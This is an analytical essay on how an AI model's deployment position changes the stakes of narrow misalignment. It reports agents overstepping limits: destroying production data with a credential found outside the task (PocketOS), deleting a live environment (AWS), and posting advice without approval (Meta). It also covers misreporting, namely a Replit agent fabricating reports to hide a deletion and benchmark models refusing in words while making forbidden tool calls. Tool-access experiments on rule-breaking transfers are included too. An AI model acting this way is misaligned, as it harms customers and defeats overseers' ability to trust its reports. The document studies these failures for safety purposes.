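# How Deployment Position Changes the Stakes of Narrow AI Misalignment

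## Disposition, affordance and position: the terms and the claim

Narrow misalignment is a harmful or unintended tendency that appears only in some subjects or situations, in an AI model that otherwise behaves as its developers intended. For example, a language model may follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and answer honestly nearly all the time, but still flatter its users or overstep the limits of a task. Developers want to know which of these flaws to worry about most. They could rank flaws by subject, treating a flaw in answers about biology as worse than one in answers about cooking. They could also rank them by how the model is deployed, on the view that the same flaw can be trivial or disastrous depending on what the model can act on, who follows its advice and what people can undo afterwards.

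Suppose a model sometimes fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses instead of checking. As a chatbot, it gives someone the wrong release year for a film. The same model, given credentials for a company's live systems and asked to clear out some test data, guesses which of two databases is the test one and deletes the customers' records. When a civil servant has it draft a briefing for a minister, it guesses how many households a policy affects, and nobody rechecks the figure before the minister decides. When it writes a laboratory protocol, it guesses the concentration of a reagent, and a technician loses three weeks to an experiment that could never have worked, or breathes in something harmful.

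The model and its habit are the same in all four cases.

### The terms

Researchers distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) treat a capability as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. A disposition, which they and many others call a propensity, is a tendency to behave in a certain way in a given kind of situation. A model can easily have a capability without being disposed to use it. For example, it may know how to talk somebody through building a bioweapon but reliably decline to do it.

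The guessing habit has a name in this literature, and not a pretty one. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measure "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to pronounce on things one does not know, with prudent silence at the other end of the scale. More capability generally helps with a task. With a disposition, both too much and too little can hurt, so they give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. If θ is the strength of the model's disposition, they take the probability of success to be proportional to

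σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and a sets how sharply success falls away at the limits. After some rescaling, success is certain in the middle of the band and roughly a coin toss at its edges. They illustrate this with a system that prefers red things and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the slightest preference for red makes it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can like red a good deal and still choose correctly. The task decides how much bias it will tolerate.

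The study tested six families of language models, shifting each one's dispositions in both directions, and found that a disposition estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks the models had not yet faced. This is decent evidence that a disposition can be measured and persists across tasks. It does not show how high the stakes are, because each failed item counts as one failure regardless of how much harm it would cause.

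An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a model, such as a tool, a credential or a network connection. This definition is close to the one in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that can read posts on a social media site but lacks permission to publish any. (Both groups work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour.) A system's technical settings often allow more than its job requires. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists technical permissions that exceed the needs of the assigned task as its first hazardous state. The agent with the two databases,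 for example, had credentials for everything, although its assignment covered only the test data.

Position is the widest of these terms. It means a model's whole place in a deployment: its affordances and permissions, who acts on its output, who checks it, and what anyone can reverse. Cases like the briefing require a wider term than "affordance". The model that writes for the minister produces text and has no more tools than the chatbot, but the two differ in who reads the text and what that reader is about to sign. Several other hazards in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also concern position: staff build a model's outputs into other work without independent verification, operations run faster than overseers can detect and intervene, or the architecture creates dependencies that rule out a safe rollback. An assessor could find all of these without testing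 the model.

### From disposition to effect

Sharkey and colleagues explain how these pieces connect by working backwards from the effects an AI system has on the world. Those effects come from the system's behaviours, which are the outputs and actions it produces. Behaviours depend on the system's available affordances, its capabilities and its propensities. The capabilities and propensities come from the algorithms the network has learned, which in turn depend on the training process and the computing power and data used in it. Decisions about security, deployment, training experiments and governance shape the whole chain.

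A system's capabilities can be divided into three kinds. *Absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any possible affordances. *Contextual* capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. *Reachable* capabilities also include what it could do after using its current affordances to acquire more. A chatbot saved in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it has no contextual capabilities. If a model can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so the addition is a reachable capability. Giving a system a new tool expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged.

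Their main policy recommendation is therefore that any proposal to change a system's affordances should go through an audit, with risk assessment, scenario planning and fresh evaluations. They define such changes broadly, to include new tools and plugins, looser guardrails, training on live data and a wider group of users. On this view, a model that passed its audit as a chatbot needs another before anyone gives it production credentials, even if its weights haven't changed. The amount of auditing should increase as either capabilities or affordances grow.

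They warn that a deployer can rely only so far on affordances alone. Very capable systems are attractive to thieves, might copy themselves out, and might persuade their own testers to grant them internet access, so they may end up with more affordances than the deployment form lists. They also note that dispositions are hard to measure. One demonstration proves that a model has a dangerous capability, but to establish a propensity, testers need to see what the model does in all settings or at least a representative sample of them, and the space of settings is enormous. Any measured rate of guessing therefore applies only to the settings that testers tried.

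Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young observe that harm generally does not follow directly from an output, because it depends on how the system interacts with its surroundings. They conclude that safety is a property of outcomes. For example, a wrong figure in a draft harms nobody if an analyst strikes it out, so any estimate of the stakes has to account for such checks.

### The claim as a formula

A short formula does this:

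expected harm in a position = N × p × (1 − c) × h

N is the number of occasions in a given period on which the disposition could show itself. The expression rate, p, is the share of those occasions on which it does. The catch rate, c, is the share of bad outputs or actions that someone or something stops or undoes before they cause harm, so 1 − c is the share that gets through. The last factor, h, is the average harm from a case that gets through.

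The figures in the following table are invented. In the table, p is 0.001 throughout, or one guess per thousand occasions, so that only features of the position vary.

| Position | N | p | c | h | Uncaught cases expected | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.9 | $10 | 1 | $10 |
| Agent with production credentials | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | $100,000 | 5 | $500,000 |
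| Ministerial briefing | 100 | 0.001 | 0.8 | $50 million | 0.02 | $1 million |
| Laboratory protocol | 500 | 0.001 | 0.95 | $2 million | 0.025 | $50,000 |

The chatbot and the production agent have equally many occasions to guess. The agent's errors get through five times as often, which explains a small part of the gap. The rest comes from h, which is ten thousand times larger for the agent. The briefing has a hundredth of the chatbot's occasions and twice its share of uncaught errors, but is still a hundred thousand times worse because a bad national decision does so much more harm than a wrong film date.

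An uncaught error in the laboratory does twenty times as much harm as one on the production system. The laboratory's expected total harm is still only a tenth as large, because it has a twentieth as many occasions for error and its reviewers miss one error in twenty, while the people overseeing the agent miss one in two. Ranking the two by severity alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

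If the chatbot guessed every time (p = 1), its expected harm would be $10,000, a fifth of what the laboratory suffers from a model that guesses once in a thousand times. If the company that runs the production agent sets up proper backups and raises c from 0.5 to 0.99, its expected harm falls from $500,000 to $10,000. The model's developer would have to cut the guessing rate fifty-fold to achieve the same reduction. When the catch rate is already high, even a small drop can greatly increase expected harm. If the laboratory's review slips from 95% to 90%, for example, its expected harm doubles.

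Holding p constant is a simplification, since the same model may guess more or less often when it has tools than it does in chat. The chatbot's $10 may also be too low. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that agents transform the risk by coupling output to execution, often without sandboxing or rollback, which fits the production agent well. But it also cites a series of wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT as evidence that plain text can do real damage. A user asking about films and a user in a mental health crisis are in quite different positions, even though they use the same product, and an average over both hides the higher stakes for the second.

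Others have arrived at similar factors for their own purposes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats risk in the standard way, as a combination of likelihood and severity, and separates controls that prevent failures from controls that limit the damage afterwards. It concludes that the same failure mode can justify very different controls in two deployments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's written argument that a model cannot yet scheme (covertly work against its developers). The reviewers judged how critical the deployment was by severity, exposure and controllability, which are similar to h, N and c. They found severity high, exposure substantial and controllability uncertain, and concluded that the argument was not rigorous enough for such a deployment. They were right to leave out the expression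 rate, p, because their rating determines how good the evidence about the model has to be, and so must come before anyone trusts an estimate of p.

The factor h combines several things. *AURA-Eval* (2026) rates the intrinsic harm of an action separately from the conditions that scale it. The intrinsic harm of leaking credentials is the same whether they reach one person or a thousand, but the scale differs, and so may the sensitivity of the people affected and the number of other systems that depend on the affected one. Measuring harm in dollars is also a convenience. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) keeps different kinds of harm on separate axes, chosen by the deployer, and never nets one against another, which is more honest when the harms are, say, lost money and lost lives.

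### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low-stakes alignment* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an early statement of the idea that stakes belong to the setting. Christiano wanted to isolate a part of the alignment problem to work on, rather than to develop a theory of deployment, and he did so by making an assumption about the model's situation. He defines a situation as low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average performance matters, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the model. The model may handle a new kind of input badly for a while, but this does little harm before retraining improves it.

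He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to expected utility. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions that go by before training catches up with the data. Over T decisions, the goal is for total utility to fall short of what an aligned model would have achieved by no more than the order of ρk√T. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the shortfall, so the loss per decision shrinks as the system runs on. The bound tells us something only if ρk, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small next to everything at stake. (Standard theory delivers such a bound for convex training problems. Neural networks are not convex, and Christiano argues informally that something similar should hold for them anyway.)

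Deployment choices affect both quantities. Backups lower ρ for the production agent, and more frequent retraining lowers k, without changing the model's present tendencies. But ρ is a maximum, whereas h is an average, and the difference matters for the laboratory because its $2 million might be the mean of many spoiled experiments and one outbreak. A deployer can learn most of what there is to know from expected harm in a low-stakes setting, but much less in a high-stakes one. Christiano calls the high-stakes problem "handling catastrophes" and admits he does not know quite how to formulate it.

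The stakes depend on the AI systems' capabilities as well as the setting. Christiano's condition requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from humans, and whether that holds depends partly on how capable the systems are. A low-stakes setting can also still be unsafe. Christiano describes a world so full of safeguards that every large change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and things could still deteriorate badly there if people cannot understand the pieces. In the formula, this is a case where h is small, N is huge and c is close to zero.

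People who accept the distinction can still disagree about which side a position falls on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers a system that automates alignment research inside a company, and finds it reasonable to call this a low-stakes context if the environment is secure enough and the system is not extremely superhuman. Stix and colleagues suggest that AI research and development should count as a high-stakes environment, largely because of worries that AI could speed up its own development beyond anyone's control. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the safety case sketch judges one particular arrangement and makes its verdict conditional on that arrangement's security. Stix and colleagues label a whole field of activity, which is rather like ranking by subject.

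### Domain rankings and the two theses

A domain ranking orders kinds of misalignment by how dangerous their subject area is, regardless of deployment. A developer might put biology at the top, then cybersecurity, then medicine and law, with film trivia near the bottom. Guessing about a pathogen would then count as worse than guessing about a tax deadline in every product.

Developers have good reasons to want such a list. A developer releases one model to many customers, cannot see most of what they do with it, and must decide whether to release it after limited testing and before some of the deployments exist. The prompt usually reveals the subject but often not the position. When the developer doesn't know where an answer will end up, the subject is a fair proxy for how bad the worst case could be. Developers already reason this way about capabilities. Stix and colleagues recorded in 2025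 that Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which is a property of the model wherever it runs.

The proxy is a weaker guide to dispositions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is a benchmark that tags test questions by both subject and the behaviour they probe. Most of its items on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fall under science, and about a third of its items on sycophancy fall under politics, so a ranking by subject is partly an unintended ranking by behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) further trained aligned models on bad answers from a single domain and a single task, such as tutoring. The misbehaviour spread to other domains, often at nearly the same rate, and varied more with the task than with the subject. If ordinary flaws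 follow the same pattern, the subject is little help in estimating p, and a domain ranking can rest only on h. They may not, because the experimenters produced these flaws on purpose.

The value of h also varies greatly within a domain. Stix and colleagues compare two military systems, one that transliterates archival documents and one in active use for targeting. They add that a malfunction is not necessarily more likely in a high-stakes context, but it does more harm when it happens.

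All of this supports the weak thesis that position changes the stakes of a given disposition, which hardly anyone disputes. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from the US National Science Foundation, records a consensus that the same action may be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of somebody who needs care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) holds that both the likelihood and the severity of losing control of an AI system depend heavily on where and how people deploy it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, observes that an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy and unacceptable in a legal context. That example still sorts uses by subject, though, and legal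 contexts include both a law student's revision notes and a court filing, where the stakes differ.

The strong thesis goes further and holds that assessments by position should *replace* the domain ranking. An assessor would rate a disposition in a particular position instead of giving it one rating for all positions. Such a rating is a disposition-times-affordance assessment, though "affordance" here has to cover the whole position, including checks and readers. Someone can accept the weak thesis, reject this one and still give each disposition a single rating, just as manufacturers print one grade on a tyre even though it grips differently on ice and on dry road.

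The strong thesis follows from the weak one only if positions within a domain differ enough to change the ranking. The invented laboratory, for example, came third of four, though its subject would have put it first. Someone must also know the position when the decision is made, and estimate c and h well enough to do better than the crude proxy of subject matter. For a general-purpose model, this is often the customer, who knows the databases and the review procedures, while the developer knows the model and has the evidence about p.

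## Coding agents with access to production systems

Agents like the one that guesses wrong between two databases exist in practice. Software companies let coding agents run commands as well as write code, and some of those commands reach production, the live systems customers depend on. Many teams also keep a staging environment, a separate copy where they can break things without affecting customers.

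### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the loss of its production database to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, caused the loss. Railway, a hosting company, stored the data.

Most of this account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who was angry and had already contacted lawyers. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it was using. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database. To do this, it needed an API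 token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway's application programming interface (API). The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete volumes.

The agent then sent a single command that deleted the volume holding the production data. The API required no confirmation, and Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume, and the latest copy he could recover was three months old.

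When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without verifying this or reading Railway's documentation. It also listed instructions it said it had broken. One was never to guess, and another was not to run destructive commands in git, which developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the second rule didn't strictly cover it, but the agent still violated the rule's intent.

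Futurism rightly cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. When a language model explains its actions afterwards, it produces a plausible account of the conversation so far, which may not match what caused the action. Part of the statement is easy to check, though, because a session log would record whether the agent opened the documentation before it sent the command.

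Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command, that the token was on the user's machine, and that no one had given an instruction to delete a database. It differs from Crane's account on the token and the backups. Crane says every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, some limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the easiest way through the set-up produced a token with more access than the work required. Abdelwahab also says that the backups only looked gone in Railway's interface, and that the company keeps disaster-recovery copies off-site.

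### What the undo changed

On Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Most of the harm to the rental firms therefore came from the wait for somebody with the right access to take up the case.

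Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems by hand, already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API did not. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, extends the 48 hours to volume deletions through the API, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. Nobody retrained the model, so it could make the same guess with the same token again, but PocketOS would now have 48 hours to recover its volume.

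Whether an action can be reversed depends on the agent's position, specifically the route its command takes, the copies the provider keeps and the people who can reach them. The PocketOS agent called deleting a volume the most irreversible action possible, but the same deletion was reversible from the dashboard and permanent through the API. Another Railway customer had found this out eleven days before the PocketOS incident. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same API command while trying to fix a conflict between them. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, yet Railway did recover PocketOS's data after its leadership stepped in.

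An undo contributes to the catch rate, c, only if somebody uses it in time. This can be written as

c = b + (1 − b) × n × r

where b is the share of bad deletions that something stops before they run, n is the share of the rest that people notice while the undo is still open, and r is the share of those that they manage to restore. Before the repair, Railway's API had no confirmation step and offered customers no undo, so c was zero as far as a customer could count on it. Afterwards c equals n × r. With invented values of 0.95 for n and 0.9 for r, it comes to 0.855.

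Both values can fall short. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a post on Railway's help forum, a user describes accidentally deleting a development database, reattaching the volume to a service before the deadline, and still being unable to browse the data. As for n, Crane noticed his loss within minutes, but a company might not notice that an archive it opens once a quarter is missing until long after 48 hours. The undo also doesn't help if an agent empties the tables inside a volume without deleting the volume itself.

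The precaution is still needed with newer models. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one in July, and how the backups saved only part of the data.

### Replit and Amazon

An earlier deletion, in July 2025, involved an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software largely by describing what they want. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, which relays a commentary by Art Poghosyan of the security company Britive, the agent deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives and companies, then fabricated reports that covered up the deletion.

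The fabrication lowers n, the share of deletions that people notice in time. Suppose an agent's false reports reduce n from 95% to 50%. With r still at 0.9, the share of deletions that get through nearly quadruples, from 14.5% to 55%. An agent that misreports its work lowers the catch rate for all its other faults, although the formula treats p and c as separate numbers. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, gave a damning account of itself when Crane asked.

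The facts are more contested for a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. GeekWire summarises a *Financial Times* report in which four people familiar with the interruption said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

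Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. According to its post, the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon has nevertheless made peer review mandatory for production access. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a repost of a report from The Verge, explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but here it had its operator's permissions, which a human mistake had made broader than expected.

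The *Financial Times* reported a second incident. Amazon called that claim "entirely false" in its post, but an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. The dispute seems to be about which part of the company was affected.

### Wrong access or wrong agent?

The two accounts of the December outage place the blame differently, but the causes they describe are compatible. If Kiro had not chosen deletion, the overly broad permissions would have caused no damage that day. If the permissions had been right, two people would have had a chance to stop the plan. In the formula, reducing either p or 1 − c to zero removes the expected harm, so it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the outage. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security attributes the PocketOS deletion to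 "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". He offers this as an alternative to blaming the model, but his phrase includes both causes.

Amazon argues more convincingly that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or through manual action. The volume lost on Railway on 13 April supports this, if a person did delete it as the post suggests. Gizmodo replies that a person could have caused Amazon's outage but didn't. Neither point settles much without figures for how often engineers and agents make such mistakes, which nobody in this dispute has offered. If engineers with a given permission delete a live environment once in ten million actions and agents do so once in ten thousand, it is reckless to give agents the permission even though it is tolerable for engineers to have it.

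There is some reason to expect a gap. Railway's changelog notes that agents move faster than people and take more turns, which raises N, and that a person hesitates before running a bad command while an agent calls the next tool. Railway's API had long served deployment scripts that run the same commands every time. Access that suited those scripts became too broad once agents could improvise with it, so the access was a problem partly because of how agents behave.

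The explanations do imply different fixes. Crane demands confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored away from the data, published recovery times, and safeguards enforced outside the agent's instructions. All five would change the model's deployment position without changing the model. Railway and Amazon likewise announced repairs to access and recovery. This is sensible, since a hosting company can change its API in a week but can't retrain Claude. But these repairs don't change p, so the next unprotected system faces the same odds.

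PocketOS shows a further difficulty with fixing access alone. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane and Abdelwahab both say that the agent found it. Kiro acted with permissions that somebody had given it, whereas the PocketOS agent picked up an affordance from outside its assignment. A list of the credentials that Crane had meant the agent to use would have missed the one that mattered. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, the deletion was a *reachable* capability, and a deployer has to search the agent's surroundings to find those. (Test agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 took the same pattern much further.)

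### Harm through advice

In March 2026 an agent at Meta caused a serious security incident by posting wrong advice on an internal discussion board. According to Futurism, a software engineer had used the in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on the board, and the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted over two hours. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", the second-highest level on its scale, and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

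Meta's spokesperson said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks would have prevented the exposure. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes a "rogue" agent that acted without approval. Meta's description understates the importance of the posting. The engineer who had prompted the agent would normally have read its answer first, and the agent removed that check by publishing directly. "Rogue" is too strong, since the agent changed no settings itself.

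The exposure was possible because the employee who followed the agent's advice had the necessary permissions. When people follow an agent's advice without checking it, the agent can in effect do whatever the most privileged of them can do. Tighter limits on the agent's own credentials would have prevented the exposure only if they had also stopped it from posting. The same holds for models that advise officials, whose powers can be far greater.

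Amazon describes a similar case in a separate post about outages on its retail site. It says one outage involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company again describes the cause as unrelated to AI. It adds that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, a problem that corresponds to h in the formula.

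The incidents differ mainly in what stood between the bad output and the harm:

| Incident | Behaviour that counts towards p | What determined c | Harm, h |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deletes a volume on an unchecked assumption, with a token from outside the task | No confirmation or customer undo in the API | A weekend of disrupted rentals; Railway later recovered the data |
| Same command after Railway's change | The same | 48-hour undo, if someone notices and can use it | Interruption until somebody restores the volume |
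| Replit | Deletes a production database, then fabricates reports | False reports make discovery harder | Deletion of records on over 1,200 executives and companies |
| AWS, December 2025 | Deletes and recreates a live environment | Operator's permissions let the agent avoid two-person sign-off | Up to 13 hours without one cost-tracking service in one region |
| Meta | Posts wrong advice without approval | The prompter could not review it and the reader did not check | About two hours of exposed data; no known misuse |
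| Amazon retail | Gives wrong advice based on an old wiki | The engineer followed the advice | An outage on the retail site |

None of these reports gives N or a value for p. They describe failures but not how many similar tasks the agents completed safely, and reporters seldom hear about a guess that a reviewer caught. So the cases cannot show that coding agents guess often. They are better evidence about c and h. PocketOS and AWS are useful to compare because both agents deleted something live. At AWS a cost report went missing and, by Amazon's account, no customer asked about it, while at PocketOS small firms could not tell who had booked their cars.

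### Error or misalignment?

Some readers will object that none of this is misalignment, because the PocketOS agent was working on its task, acted on a false assumption about what a command would do, and had no evident purpose of its own. A tired engineer could make the same mistake. Abdelwahab finds it unsurprising that "a next word predictor" would behave this way.

If a model couldn't have known better, its failure looks like a problem of capability rather than disposition. The advice from Amazon's outdated wiki may be an example. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* points to another. Junctions are links that make one folder appear inside another, and a program that mishandles them can delete files it was never meant to touch. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* seems to describe the same incident and names Claude Code,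 Anthropic's coding agent.

The PocketOS agent, by contrast, could have read the documentation or asked Crane, but it went ahead without checking, even though by his account its instructions told it not to guess. It also searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. If it tends to do this across many tasks, that is narrow misalignment, with or without malice. A single deletion can't establish that tendency, however, and an agent that checks 9,999 times and fails to check once would be more reliable than most engineers. The fabricated reports at Replit come closer to what people usually mean by misalignment, though "cover-up" is an interpretation of motive, and TechTarget reports it second-hand.

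The label given to a bad action doesn't change the effect of position once the action and the safeguards are fixed. Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours whether the deletion came from a mistaken belief, a disregard for instructions or a human administrator's slip. The factor p measures how often the bad action occurs, regardless of why. A deployer deciding whether to give an agent a production token can therefore ask what the agent could delete and who could restore it without first settling philosophical questions about the agent's mind.

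The cause matters more when someone tries to lower p. Better documentation may correct a false belief about staging volumes, and Railway now offers agents written guides to how its platform works. Documentation will help less with an agent that was told not to guess and guessed anyway, which probably has to be fixed in training. The cause also affects whether people can use the undo in time. They can find the loss more easily if the agent made a mistake and has no reason to hide it. But an agent that tends to conceal its failures could report for three days that all was well, by which time Railway would have permanently deleted the volume.

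## Experiments that compare a model in chat with the same model using tools

The invented table of four deployments gave the model the same expression rate in each one, one guess per thousand occasions. A deployer makes the same assumption when it tests a model in chat, finds few lapses and then gives it production credentials. The deletion at PocketOS cannot show whether the assumption is correct, because nobody ran the same model on the same request without the tools. Several groups have now made that comparison, or something close to it, and they mostly find that the rate changes, sometimes enormously, although the evidence in some of the studies is weaker than their abstracts suggest.

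### One request, with and without a transfer tool

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank whose rules forbid transfers over $1,000 and structuring, which means splitting a large payment into smaller ones to stay under the limit. They gave the same prompts to two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in three configurations. In chat, the model had no tools. In the "Soft World" it had a transfer tool, and the software recorded forbidden transfers but let them through. In the "Hard World" the software blocked forbidden transfers. There were five kinds of prompt: plain requests, and requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic first, claimed an administrator's authority, or described an emergency. Each kind had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,500 runs across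 both models and all three configurations.

Llama never broke the rules in chat. The table gives its violation rates with tools, and Mistral's in both conditions.

| Kind of prompt | Llama with tools | Mistral in chat | Mistral with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic first | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 2% | 26% |
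| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the prompt requested a $2,000 transfer, described as an internal correction. In chat, the model cited the limit and refused. When it had the tool in the Soft World, it proposed two transfers of $1,000 and made both.

The abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly in chat is wrong for Mistral. With or without tools, Mistral broke the limit 18% of the time in emergencies and kept to it on plain requests. Llama, oddly, behaved best in emergencies. The increase in misbehaviour with tools therefore depended on the model and the wording of the request. The 85% in the abstract is the highest of ten rates.

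A larger problem is that the chat model had no way to make a transfer. The study compares what a model says in one condition with what it does in another, and some of the jump could come from this difference. A fairer control would ask the chat model to write the exact command it would send, and score that. Yu and colleagues designed their prompts as stress tests and expect lower rates in routine use. Both models are also well behind those that companies deploy as agents in late 2026.

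### Attempts and completed violations

A forbidden transfer that the software blocks does no harm, but it still counts towards p, the expression rate. An evaluator who counts only completed violations therefore measures p × (1 − c). Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden transfer on 20% of occasions and the software blocks 95% of these attempts, so violations go through on 1% of occasions. If the deployer mistakes that 1% for p and moves the agent to a system without the block, their estimate of p will be too low by a factor of twenty.

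Yu and colleagues distinguish attempted violations from completed ones and report that, on the arithmetic prompts, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. They conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts. This doesn't fit their design, because the 41% comes from the Soft World, where the software blocked nothing. They also say that the agent saw the same information in both worlds and that the models ran without randomness, so its first move should have been identical. Yet in their example it made two small transfers in one world and attempted a single large one in the other. The gap may even come from dividing the same number of cases by different totals, since 41 is 82% of 50 and 41% of 100. The distinction is worth keeping, but these two figures are poor evidence of how large the difference is.

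*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) separates the two measures more cleanly. The study gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals, finance and education. In most scenarios, a user asks for records that the rules put off limits. Software counts a forbidden call when the model makes it, before anything can block it. The benchmark produced 17,420 usable runs, some with enforcement and some without.

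Enforcement did not detectably change how often models attempted forbidden calls. The largest change for any model was 4.5 percentage points, and the study would probably have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points. But the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in its reply fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. In the formula, enforcement raised c and left p roughly unchanged.

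However, the design gave deterrence little chance to appear, because a model learns about the enforcement only when the software denies a call, after it has already made the attempt that counts. Announcing the controls beforehand might change the result, though not necessarily for the better. In one run Claude recognised a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around safety training) and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then decided to "let the access controls handle" permission and requested four production secrets. The controls blocked the requests. If a model takes more risks because it expects the controls to catch them, then p depends partly on c.

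Cartagena and Teixeira mention, as a preliminary observation, that when the software blocks a task, some models stop, while others try a different tool or report that they finished the task. Retrying gives a faulty check more chances to fail, and a false report lowers the catch rate, as happened at Replit.

### Refusing in words and making the call

The "gap" in the benchmark's name refers to a run in which the model makes the forbidden call but refuses the request in its final message. This happened in 219 runs even when the system prompt told the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool and to explain its refusal instead of proceeding. Those runs were about 5% of the total for that prompt and included all six models. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) where it refused in words, compared with 7% for Claude. An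 overseer who read only the messages would have missed most of GPT-5.2's violations in the runs where it claimed to refuse.

Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The scorer uses the last message, after all tool calls, so it counts a gap when a model opens a patient's record, then reconsiders and declines to pass anything on. The model in that case did still open the record, but it shared nothing from it. The benchmark also takes the text and the tool calls from the same run. Because it has no separate chat condition, it can't show what the model would have done without tools.

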